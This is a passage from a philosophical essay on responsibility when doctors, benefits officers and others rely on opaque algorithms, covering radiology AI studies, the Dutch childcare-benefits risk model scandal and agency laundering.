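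Baum and colleagues can accept all of this. Their argument is about moral responsibility, and they allow that leaving a responsibility gap may sometimes be justifiable if the people affected are compensated for having no one to hold responsible. But compensation does not remove the need for explanations. Even under strict liability, April would have to show that the system had treated her unfairly, which she may be unable to do if nobody knows what her rank was based on. And if she won, she would not learn from the payment whether Herbert had known what he was doing.

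## Doctors who rely on a diagnostic network

A rejected job applicant wants to know why the recruiter turned her down, but a patient who has an X-ray mainly wants to know whether she has cancer, and may not care how her doctor finds out. If a network detects cancers more reliably than doctors do, perhaps its reliability is all a doctor needs to know about it.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a Google network that reads mammograms, or breast X-rays. Its developers trained it on 91,000 images from British and American women whose diagnoses doctors already knew. In tests, it reduced missed cancers by 9.4% and false alarms by 5.7% compared with American radiologists. But it missed some cancers that all six radiologists in the test found.

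A radiologist who uses a network like this sees the patient's scan and records, the network's diagnosis, and perhaps a confidence score. He can look up how often the network has been right, but neither he nor the developers can tell what in the scan led to the diagnosis. In Müller's terms, this is standard rather than shallow opacity.

In the main example Lang and colleagues discuss, a radiologist suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant, but a network with a better record than his rates it benign with high confidence. He may have disagreed with the network several times before and been wrong. He defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, treatment starts too late, and the patient dies. Without the network, he would have acted on his suspicion.

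### Trusting what works

The ethicist Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors should not insist on explanations at the expense of accuracy. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could say how it relieves pain. According to Lang and colleagues, London also points out that experienced doctors size up a patient as a whole, in a way that is often neither transparent nor well documented. Where nobody understands the underlying causes, he thinks it is wrong to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, because the less accurate system would leave some patients undiagnosed and send others for needless tests.

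Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view in 2021 with a theory of justified belief called "computational reliabilism". Under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it yields trustworthy results most of the time. She may trust a chemotherapy dose because a reliable system calculated it, even if she cannot follow the calculation. In a passage that Buijsman quotes, they say their theory solves the problem of opacity in an unusual way, since "it makes no attempts to solve it".

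Reliability here depends not only on test results but also on how people designed and maintain the system, and on what experts know about the subject. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well in a test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a sign of criminality. So even on this theory, somebody needs a rough idea of what an output is based on. This is easy for mammograms in general, because they do contain signs of cancer, but it is harder to rule out that a network has learned to recognise the scanner that one hospital uses for its sickest patients.

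The argument from opacity is weaker here than in the recruiter's case. It assumes that what the user has done depends on the basis for the output, as it did when Herbert rejected April. But when the radiologist leaves a tumour alone, it matters most whether he has left a cancer untreated, and that depends on the tumour, not on the basis for the network's output.

The radiologist also knows that he is leaving a tumour alone because of a test that is occasionally wrong, and he knows roughly how often. He is accountable for taking that risk, as Herbert was when he knew the 10% figure. If every alternative was riskier, he can justify his decision to the patient's family in the same way a doctor could after a blood test missed a disease.

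### What an average leaves out

An error rate is an average over the patients in a test. Suppose that one in ten women has dense breast tissue, which makes mammograms harder to read, and that a network is wrong about 12% of these women and 2% of the others. Its overall error rate is 3% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%). A radiologist who knows only this average knows that the test is imperfect, but he doesn't know that it is four times as likely to be wrong about a woman with dense tissue as he thinks.

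Measuring the 12% would solve this problem, because the radiologist could then use the figure without any explanation of the network. But a patient may have dense tissue, a scar from an earlier operation and a scan from an old machine, and perhaps nobody has tested the network on enough women like her. The radiologist can see the scar and would like to know whether the network treated it as one, which a table of error rates would not show.

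Patients have a related difficulty. Buijsman grants that people can challenge the use of a system if they know its purpose, its biases and how well it performs. But to challenge a decision about themselves, they may need to know the reasoning behind it, because a patient can accept all the facts in her file and still think the doctor drew the wrong conclusion from them.

Doctors also cannot count on learning from their own patients that a system is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports two experiments in which physicians received an AI classification that wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. In the first, the treatment worked equally well for everyone, and in the second it did not work at all. Although the physicians saw whether patients recovered, most gave the treatment more often to the "highly sensitive" patients and judged it more effective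 for them. Lang's radiologist may be right to defer to the network after it was right in several disagreements, but a few remembered cases are poor evidence of reliability. Durán and Jongsma's theory works best where someone has tested the system systematically and told the doctor the results.

### Values in the threshold

A diagnostic network often produces a probability of cancer, and a further rule turns that probability into advice. Babic and Cohen describe how developers can program such a rule, such as one that applies a label whenever the probability exceeds 50%. In medicine, choosing this threshold involves a value judgment about which errors a doctor should prefer, which even a perfectly measured error rate does not determine.

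Let *p* be the probability that a patient has cancer, *M* the harm of missing it and *B* the harm of a needless biopsy. Without a biopsy, the expected harm is *pM*. With one, it is (1 − *p*)*B*, if we ignore the discomfort of biopsies that do find cancer. So a biopsy is the better choice when

p > B / (B + M)

A threshold of 50% would make sense only if a missed cancer were no worse than a needless biopsy. If a missed cancer is 9 times as bad, the threshold should be 10%, and if it is 19 times as bad, 5%.

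Suppose a patient's probability of cancer is 8%. The radiologist's screen shows that the patient needs a biopsy if the developers set the threshold at 5%, but not if they set it at 10%, even though the network's analysis of her scan is the same. If the patient thinks that missing a cancer would be 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold that fits her view is 5%. If the developers chose 10%, a radiologist who follows the advice acts on a judgment that the patient rejects, and both may be unaware of this.

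The choice also affects how accurate the system appears to be. In the following invented example, 50 of 1,000 women have cancer. The last two columns give the total harm, counting each needless biopsy as 1.

| Threshold | Cancers missed | Needless biopsies | Correct advice | Harm if a missed cancer counts as 9 | Harm if it counts as 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 60 | 93.0% | 150 | 250 |
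| 5% | 3 | 150 | 84.7% | 177 | 207 |

Lowering the threshold finds seven more cancers but leads to 90 more needless biopsies, or about 13 for each extra cancer found. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than 13 times as bad as a needless biopsy should prefer the lower threshold, even though the network's advice would be correct less often. London could reply that hospitals should give the two kinds of error the right weights when they measure accuracy. That is reasonable, but someone has to choose the weights, and patients disagree about them.

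This is a serious gap in a doctor's knowledge of her own act, because the epistemic condition covers what is at stake and what the alternatives are. But it is easy to close, and nobody has to understand the inside of the network to do so. The developers know the threshold and can publish it. Better still, the system could display the 8% and let the doctor and patient decide what to do about it.

Other value judgments are harder to see. Developers may penalise missed cancers more heavily than false alarms during training, so that the resulting score is no longer a plain probability. The Google developers labelled their training images as cancer or no cancer, which puts a slow-growing tumour that might never trouble a woman of 85 in the same class as an aggressive one in a woman of 40. Doctors can find out about such choices by asking how the developers trained the system, but few will think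 to do so.

### Whether explanations help doctors notice errors

An explanation is valuable to the radiologist if it helps him notice when the network is wrong about this patient. Babic and Cohen doubt that the usual explanations can do this. They call explanations from methods such as LIME "insincere-by-design" because such explanations rationalise an output after the fact. Two developers could also explain the same diagnosis differently, because each has to choose how to measure similarity, error and complexity, and mathematics does not dictate these choices.

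Babic and Cohen also argue that explanations from a second model cannot support blame or praise. We usually need to know a person's reasons before we can blame her, and these explanations often leave out what actually produced the network's output. Relying on one, a doctor could write in a patient's file that the network had responded to the edge of the tumour when it had responded to something else. Babic and Cohen would rather have people choose between a transparent model and a more accurate one, but that choice is hard in image-reading because black-box models seem to do better with data as complex as a scan.

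An early experiment gave some support to these doubts. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each saw two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with an AI model's predictions. Some predictions came from a standard model and some from a model the researchers deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

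Standard predictions with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the explanations had not offset the harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites this result to argue that people should put more effort into verifying AI systems and less into explaining them.

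The explanations in this experiment were images. Such images usually highlight the parts of an X-ray that most affected the output. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the left lung learns where to look, but not what the network detected there, and she can easily supply her own guess.

Language models can explain their answers in words, which a doctor can compare with what she knows. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, randomly divided into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The other three received the output of GPT-4, an older language model, with its mistakes left in. Each of these three groups saw a different format: a single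 diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who received a single diagnosis. The list of possible diagnoses gave no significant benefit. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

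Their figures for wrong advice don't clearly support that conclusion. When the model was wrong, radiologists followed its step-by-step argument in 30.4% of cases. They followed a wrong single diagnosis about as often, in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the brief text around it was accurate. The clearest difference was with the list, whose top diagnosis they accepted in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where it was wrong.

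Some of the benefit may have come from better advice, since the model diagnosed 80% of patients correctly when it gave step-by-step reasoning and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. One analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured the step-by-step format. Another included only patients whom the model diagnosed correctly in every format or incorrectly in every format. It found no significant advantage, but it left out the patients for whom the format could have mattered most. The experiment is good evidence that some kinds of AI advice help radiologists more than others, but weaker evidence that explanations help them notice when the advice is wrong.

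Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a different kind of support, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

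The effect of the sources becomes clearer if we look at the cases in which the system could have helped or harmed a physician.

| | Physician thought a source supported the system's answer | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician wrong at first: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| System wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

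Physicians who found no support for a wrong answer nearly always resisted it, but most who thought they had found support gave up a correct diagnosis. The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Still, the sources seem to have persuaded physicians of both right and wrong answers.

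A physician who is misled in this way is still better able to answer for her decision than Lang's radiologist. She can tell the patient what she read and why she thought it applied, and another physician can show her where she misread it. Her mistake is like misapplying a textbook. The source is evidence about the disease, but it does not show her how the system arrived at its answer. As Chanda and colleagues point out, a system can cite relevant documents and still give an answer that does not reflect them.

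Other recent studies have mostly found small effects or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the important regions. The further gain from the map was not significant. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Explanations improved their results overall, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

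Doctors do catch some of an AI system's errors. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports that physicians in a simulated intensive care unit stopped an AI system's unsafe treatment recommendations more often than its safe ones, though they did not stop every unsafe one. They paid more attention to the unsafe recommendations but no more attention to the explanations that came with them. Presumably they recognized the danger from their own knowledge of how to treat the patient rather than from the explanations.

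A doctor is to blame for missing an error in a diagnosis only if it was reasonable to expect her to notice it. The experiments suggest that many competent doctors would not have noticed, even when the network explained its diagnosis. A hospital that knows this cannot pass responsibility on to her by adding an explanation, such as a coloured map, to every diagnosis and arguing that she could have known about the error.

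### Giving the network a different job

Buijsman opposes the arrangement described so far, in which the doctor accepts or overrules an answer, and he argues on London's own terms. An accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people have to use its answers well. In one experiment he cites, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it, mostly because they kept their own answer 72% of the time when they disagreed with the system. Doctors can also fail to use a system's answers well. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups of radiologists.

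Buijsman proposes that hospitals use the opaque system at another point in the process instead of leaving the diagnosis to it. He admits that if people really do get better results with such a system, there is no objection to it on the basis of results. But he also cares about patients' ability to understand and contest what happens to them.

He describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests hypotheses and the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, but does not give a diagnosis. The doctor makes the diagnosis from test results she understands, and can explain it without mentioning the AI. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system independently examined the images, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman had further tests. The procedure saved work and found more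 cancers.

This is a promising way to keep doctors accountable for the diagnoses they make, but it helps less with the ones they miss. If the sepsis system never suggests the right hypothesis, the doctor can explain every test she ordered but not why she didn't order another. Spitzer and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about this, since they suggest that a list of five named diagnoses made radiologists less likely to think of a sixth. A system that recommends tests may be safer than a list, because a test can show that all the hypotheses are wrong, but it can still draw a doctor's attention away from the right diagnosis.

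The AI in the screening trial is opaque too. A woman whom only the AI flagged may ask why she has to come back, and nobody can tell her what it detected. She can at least get an answer from the doctor who does the follow-up tests. That seems acceptable for a recall, but it would be much less acceptable for an operation.

### Owning an outcome together

Lang and colleagues expect systems to improve until doctors often have a moral duty to defer to them, so they ask what should happen when a radiologist rightly defers and the patient dies. They do not blame the radiologist for the part of the outcome that came from the network's opacity. Yet doctors normally have duties to anticipate errors, explain a diagnosis, answer for harm and prevent the same mistake from recurring. A person can have a duty only if she can fulfil it, and it is unclear whether anyone can fulfil these duties when the network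 is a black box. Each of the four may therefore leave a responsibility gap.

Lang and colleagues propose that the people involved fill the gaps by voluntarily taking on responsibility. The hospital and its staff would take on the duties to explain and to answer for harm, while the developers and their company would take on the duties to anticipate and correct errors. A doctor might do her part by saying "it was my fault". They think saying this can both admit a fault and make someone responsible for something nobody was responsible for before.

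Accepting responsibility in such a case would normally go beyond the call of duty. Lang and colleagues put it in an unusual category, which the philosopher Shlomo Cohen calls "forced supererogation". Accepting the responsibility is especially praiseworthy, and nobody deserves blame for refusing it, but refusing is still wrong. One reason they give is that everyone involved chose to make or use the network knowing that it would sometimes be wrong and that nobody would be able to say why.

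In their example of an apology, the radiologist tells the patient that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that he did not recommend a biopsy, and that this did grave harm. He adds that the patient's health was his responsibility and that he is sorry to have failed. He understands everything he is apologising for, because he knows that he deferred to the network, why he did so, and what happened as a result. So it seems that a person can take responsibility for an outcome without understanding the system that contributed to it, if he understands his own part and the risk he took. Kiener's lorry driver can do the same, and a doctor who chose the tool has more to answer for than a driver who only had bad luck.

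But the radiologist cannot take on blameworthiness in this way. Unlike a debt, it can't pass from one person to another, because it depends on what he knew and did at the time. If he chose carefully and then declares himself at fault, his statement is generous but false. The family can fittingly demand an answer from him afterwards, and perhaps help or compensation, but it still would not be fitting to blame him for the death.

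Lang and colleagues say that a doctor who uses an opaque network chooses to be ignorant of the basis of the diagnosis, that one who refuses to use it chooses to keep human errors and biases, and that the ignorance is culpable either way. This is in tension with their claim that the people involved are blameless. If the doctor's ignorance were culpable, she would be indirectly responsible for the harm, and accepting responsibility would be no more than her duty. But if both options left her ignorant of something and she chose the safer one, it is hard to see what she did wrong.

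The duty to explain is a bigger problem. If the hospital cannot explain why the network rated a tumour benign, promising to take responsibility for the explanation will not produce one, and the radiologist's apology does not contain one. By the principle that Lang and colleagues rely on, the hospital cannot have a duty to give an explanation it cannot produce, even if someone volunteers to take that duty on. The hospital can explain why it bought the network, how well it had tested it and why its doctors defer to it. That may be what most families want to know, but it is a different duty from explaining the network's rating.

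A family also has little protection if it depends on people volunteering to take responsibility. Developers who refuse to do so are blameless on this view, and a hospital's lawyers may advise its doctors not to admit fault. Lang and colleagues reply that a tool which reduces errors should reduce lawsuits overall. That may reassure a hospital, but it does little to help a radiologist decide what to say to one family. Psychologists have begun to test whether people even feel responsible after relying on a machine.

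Opacity can interfere less with the duty to prevent a repetition. Lang and colleagues recall a New York hospital that mistakenly discharged a 12-year-old boy, who died of sepsis soon afterwards. The hospital introduced a new discharge policy with additional checklists, partly as something it owed to his family. Developers who don't know why a network missed a cancer can retrain it on its errors, but they can't be sure that this will fix the problem. A hospital using the network can act more directly by requiring a biopsy for any tumour a radiologist suspects, whatever the network's output. Under that policy, the patient in the example would have had a biopsy, but so would many others whose tumours the network had correctly rated benign.

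## Benefits officers and the Dutch fraud-risk model

Between 2013 and 2019, officers at the Dutch benefits agency checked tens of thousands of applications because a risk model had flagged them. The officers saw neither the model's score nor what had raised it, whereas a radiologist who defers to a network at least sees its diagnosis. More than half of these checks ended with the applicant losing some or all of a benefit.

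The agency, Toeslagen, was then part of the tax authority. It gives some 583,000 households money towards childcare in advance and reclaims the money if a family has received too much. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. Some had merely left out a signature or paid their share of the childcare costs late. The scandal, of which the risk model was only one part, came to public attention in 2018 and led to the fall of the Dutch government in 2021.

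### A model that fits on a card

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) describes the model in its July 2020 investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Each month, before the agency paid out, they ran new applications and changes through it. The model compared these with the examples on a few dozen indicators and gave each a score between 0 and 1. Officers then checked the applications with the highest scores.

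The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), sent to parliament in November, gives more detail about the model's inputs. For childcare benefit, they included the parent's income, age, debts to the agency and number of children, whether she had a partner, what kind of childcare she used and how far away it was. Paying only a small contribution herself often raised the score a lot, because officers had found more errors in such applications. The average score was 0.05, and over 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

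One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Someone with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The ministry says the indicator was included because a criminal gang had recently brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names, and because staff found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. The agency dropped the indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018, after it stopped helping to predict errors. The data protection authority later ruled that using it was unlawful and discriminatory.

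The authority had obtained eight "scorecards" dating from March 2016 to April 2019. A scorecard lists the indicators and the points for each, and an applicant's total determines her risk score. On the card for May 2018, nationality was worth 8 points for some applicants and −1 for the rest. Since the agency's director said not being Dutch raised the risk, the 8 points presumably went to people without Dutch nationality.

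If a model's owners can print it as a list of points, it is almost certainly not a deep network. Anyone with that list could have seen that nationality affected the score, in which direction and by how much.

The ministry nevertheless told parliament that it could not say how much any one indicator had affected the scores over time. It explained in its follow-up letter of December, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), that the agency had kept retraining the model and that the indicators influenced one another, so removing one would change the scores for others.

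In an invented example, an applicant gets 8 points for not being Dutch and 3 because she received her citizen service number only recently, for a total of 11. If the agency drops nationality and retrains the model, a recent number may become worth 8 points, because many of the same people have one. Her total then falls by 3 points rather than the 8 that nationality had added. An officer can see from the original card whether nationality counted against this applicant, but finding out how many families the agency checked *because* it used nationality would require retraining the model without it.

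The real model included the age of a person's citizen service number. According to the agency's own data protection assessment, this was meant to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The ministry acknowledged the link to nationality only in April 2022, in another letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022).

With that letter came *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official comparison of the people whom officers had checked after selection by the model with everyone who received the benefit. These are its figures for childcare benefit:

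| | Checked after selection | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average income of the applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Average number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average distance to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

On these figures, recipients without Dutch nationality were about six times as likely as Dutch recipients to face such a check (0.21/0.04 divided by 0.79/0.96). The nationality indicator cannot explain all of this difference, since low income and single parenthood were also associated with high scores. According to the analysis, people with low incomes receive the highest benefits, so they can build up the largest debts if something is wrong.

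### What an officer knew she was doing

An officer who opened one of these files saw the applicant's details, including nationality. The officer could phone the applicant or write to ask for documents, and then compared the application with the legal requirements. The tax authority told the data protection authority that the officer "does not know why the system selects a case". But the agency registered these jobs as "high risk", so the officer may have known about that label.

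The officer's position differs from Herbert's because he received a recommendation about whom to reject, while the model only determined whose papers she would examine, and she decided what to do about them. Two descriptions of her conduct therefore matter: she was checking a family partly because the mother was not Dutch, and she was stopping a benefit because a document was missing.

The argument from opacity works well for the first description, because she did not know that nationality had contributed to the selection and nothing in the file indicated it. But the second description does not depend on what the score was based on, and she knew that this description applied.

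Much of the harm came from how officers handled the files. Until October 2019, the agency applied the law strictly. If some information was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution, an officer could treat the whole application as unjustified and stop or reclaim the entire benefit. According to Amnesty International, families had to repay large sums at once, and some lost their homes. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, a press report, describes how a mother named Leysner, a student with three children under six, received a tax bill of over €100,000. Her ordeal lasted nine years and contributed to a depression.

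An officer does not have to understand an algorithm to see that reclaiming a whole benefit over a small unpaid sum is harsh. If the law and her instructions left her no choice, she may have an excuse, but it rests on the control condition rather than the epistemic one.

She did have some choices. In December 2024, the agency published *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a study of 2,400 files, half from the model and half from other kinds of checks. By law, the agency had to send a reminder before stopping a benefit for missing documents. Among the childcare files from the model, 221 applicants had not fully answered a request for information, and only 71 of them received a reminder. Some of this was agency policy, because in several procedures a single letter both reminded the applicant and stopped the benefit.

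Officers had more freedom over a mark that sent all of a family's later applications and changes to a manual check. The guidelines did not settle when to use it. Officers put it on 233 of the 600 childcare files from the model and on 186 of the 600 in the comparison group. A parent can reasonably ask an officer why she marked the family's file, and the officer could answer without knowing anything about the model.

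Her decisions could also affect other families, perhaps without her knowledge. The agency used the results of these checks as new training examples, so an officer who rejected an application over a trivial mistake supplied an example of an "incorrect" application, which could raise the scores of similar families. The agency also added some randomly chosen applications, which would have weakened this effect but not removed it.

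The 2024 study found no sign that officers treated people more harshly after selection by the model than after other checks. Two professors reviewed its design and results. One of its comparison groups, for housing benefit, turned out to be unsuitable, but the childcare results are reasonably clear. They do not show that the model was harmless, however. A family's chance of losing money through such a check is

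P(loss) = P(check) × P(loss | check)

The study is about how strict officers were with the people they checked. The model affected who was checked, and people without Dutch nationality were checked about six times as often. If officers were equally strict with everyone they checked, people without Dutch nationality still suffered about six times as many losses per head.

### How many people were victims of the model

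The agency used the model to select almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit and the rest for housing benefit. It reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. The organisation that compensates parents has also recognised about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people concerned as victims of the childcare benefits scandal.

Since the scandal had tens of thousands of victims, most of them probably came to the agency's attention in some other way. For example, a team that investigated childcare providers for organised fraud could get officers to check the parents who used those providers. The ministry first told parliament that those investigations had not used the model. In April 2022, it corrected this, saying that a screening team had added risk scores to its assessments and could share them with fraud investigators.

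The government announced a fixed sum for victims in January 2021. Amnesty International objected that the scheme ignored individual circumstances and offered no effective redress for discrimination by the model. Parents can claim compensation if harsh treatment followed selection by the model. As of December 2024, the government had not yet decided whether to compensate people for the selection itself, and the agency's study was meant to inform that decision.

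### Secrecy, complexity and questions nobody asked

Very little of the officers' ignorance was due to the model's complexity, though even experts found it hard to say whom the model would have selected without the nationality indicator. No one established why an indicator was associated with errors, since training finds correlations and not causes. Other facts are missing because the agency kept poor records. It did not document how it trained the model before March 2016, and it could not retrieve the 2014 indicator scores from its archive.

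The scorecard contained most of what an officer would have wanted to know, but the agency did not show it to her. In Müller's terms, this is shallow opacity. Amnesty International calls the model a "black box" because its users and the public could not see how it worked. The term is accurate, but it suggests a technical obstacle, even though the agency could have printed a few lines of explanation with each file.

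Withholding a score can be justified, because an officer who knows that a parent scored 0.95 may read the parent's documents with more suspicion. Examiners mark papers without names to avoid a similar bias. But once officers had decided a case, the agency could have told them why it was selected. The agency also did little to protect families from suspicion, because it passed scores to people investigating fraud.

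Officers had some grounds for suspicion. An officer who checked 50 childcare files would have seen, on average, ten or eleven applicants without Dutch nationality. If the files had been typical of all recipients, she would have seen about two. Few officers would have known that 4% of recipients lacked Dutch nationality, but one who noticed the pattern could have asked her manager about it.

She probably would not have received a true answer. In July 2017, the tax authority assured the data protection authority in writing that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits agency admitted in April 2019 that this letter had not been entirely correct. If the agency misinformed its regulator, an officer would probably not have learned more from her manager. So it seems that officers could have suspected discrimination but not confirmed it. They can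 be accountable for staying silent about any suspicion they had, but not for knowingly discriminating.

The analysts who chose the indicators and the managers who approved them have no such excuse. They knew that nationality was an input, and the deputy national ombudsman questioned it as early as 2013. After the agency explained the selection rules to him, he replied that they were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The Ministerie van Financiën concedes that the agency regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and yield but did not properly examine whom the model selected until late 2019. Even someone who doubts that the managers knowingly discriminated can hold them indirectly responsible, because they were warned and did not follow up.

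A parliamentary inquiry reached a similar conclusion about the organisation in 2024. According to the agency's summary in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, the inquiry found that the agency had not corrected the model for bias, that the model's use had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation, and that the agency had confused the risk of errors with the risk of fraud. The model was meant to find applications that were likely to contain mistakes, and most people who make a mistake on a form are not trying to cheat.

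We can therefore learn little about deep learning itself from this case. It shows that an organisation can keep its staff ignorant of what they are doing even when the model is simple enough to print on a card. With a deep network, disclosure would have helped less. The list of inputs would still have shown that the model used nationality, and the government could still have compared the people selected with all recipients. But nobody could have seen how many points a parent received for being foreign, and it would have been harder to discover whether the network was using other inputs as proxies for nationality.

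### Whether the agency laundered its responsibility

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a wrong that organisations can commit with automated systems. Someone launders her agency when she uses a process to take an action and the process keeps others from demanding that she account for the results.

Their example is the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. He could do it himself, but to avoid his colleagues' anger, he appoints a committee he knows will abolish it. When colleagues complain, he says it was the committee's decision. They can ask him why he set up a committee, but his real reasons stay hidden. If he had appointed the committee because he believed in democratic decisions, it would not be laundering, even if he had foreseen the same result. He would then have to account only for setting up the committee.

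Rubel and colleagues give five conditions, which the Dutch case meets to different degrees.

| Condition for agency laundering | The benefits agency |
|---|---|
| The agent is morally responsible for some matter | Met: managers were responsible for how the agency chose whom to check |
| The agent gives something else a causal role in it | Met: the model selected the applications |
| The agent presents this as neutral, relevant or reliable | Partly met: the agency described the model as an estimate of the risk of errors, but for a long time the public could not find out how it worked |
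| This obscures the agent's own causal role | Doubtful: silence and a false statement did most of the obscuring |
| As a result, the agent fails to account for what happened | The agency did fail to account for it, but mostly for other reasons |

The concept of laundering fits this case badly because it requires something to point to, as the department head points to the committee. The agency could hardly point parents to a model they did not know about. When it told its regulator that nationality was not a criterion, it gave a wrong answer rather than using the model's apparent neutrality to deflect the question.

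It fits better if the officers take the place of the committee. In its letters to parliament, the ministry repeatedly stressed that the model made no automatic decisions and that officers always decided whether someone was entitled to a benefit. This is true, but it draws attention away from the decision about whom to check, which officers did not make. An officer could truthfully tell a parent that the system had selected the parent's file. A parent could thus ask both the ministry and the officer why the agency suspected her and get no answer from either. Still, the ministry made these statements while it was disclosing how the model worked and admitting serious mistakes, so they are weak evidence of laundering.

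A related concept, misfired imputation, occurs when an institution blames people who had no access to the reasons behind a decision. It would apply to the officers if the agency had punished them for discrimination they could not have detected. But the blame in the official accounts falls mostly on the strictness of the rules and the agency's institutional bias, not on individual officers.

The parents are a better example. The agency gave 3,085 of the roughly 26,000 childcare cases from the model, or 12%, a label for "intent or gross negligence", and it could refuse people with this label a payment plan they could afford. At times, a debt above a certain amount was enough to earn the label, so the agency inferred what a parent had intended from how much she owed. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no reply. (Whether people have a legal right to such an explanation also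 matters to customers whom a bank refuses credit.)

Even here, the main thing wrong with blaming a mother who forgot a signature is that she did not commit fraud. The blame would be a mistake even if the agency had explained its decision in full, though an explanation would have helped her to show that.

### What a readable model can achieve

The agency showed that officers could have known more. In September 2021, it decided to try a replacement model on 500 applications for housing benefit. Staff drew on experience to choose the indicators, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, which may mean the tenant does not know which amount to enter. One indicator is enough to select an application, and the model does not adjust its weights to past decisions. The officer knows why the application was selected and tells the applicant.

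She can therefore answer an applicant who asks "why me?", and the applicant can correct a misunderstanding at once. But neither of them can tell from a single file whether the indicator is fair. People in insecure housing may have rents that change often. If so, officers would check them more than others, even though the reason sounds sensible in each case.

Amsterdam also chose a readable model for Smart Check, a pilot for vetting welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported in June 2025 that the city measured the model's bias and then stopped the project. A readable model can show an official what counted against a particular applicant. To find out whether a model wrongly flags one group more often than another, the city has to compare its results with the correct decisions for each group, which it could also do with an opaque model. Neither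 kind of knowledge makes a model fair. People in Amsterdam still had to decide how much bias was too much, and they could do so knowingly because the city had measured it before the model came into routine use. The benefits agency made its comparison in 2022, more than two years after it had last used its model.

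## A customer refused by a credit score

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her as unable to pay that amount. Unlike many of the Dutch parents, CK knew that an automated system had counted against her. But she did not know which facts about her had produced the rating, or whether she could have done anything to improve it.

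The recruiter, the radiologist and the benefits officer all used a system's output to make a decision about someone else. CK is the person the decision was about, but she may have had a part in it too, because a credit score can depend on how someone has behaved. If late payments lower the score, a customer who pays late helps cause her own refusal, and she may not know this because the system is opaque.

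### More than five years of asking

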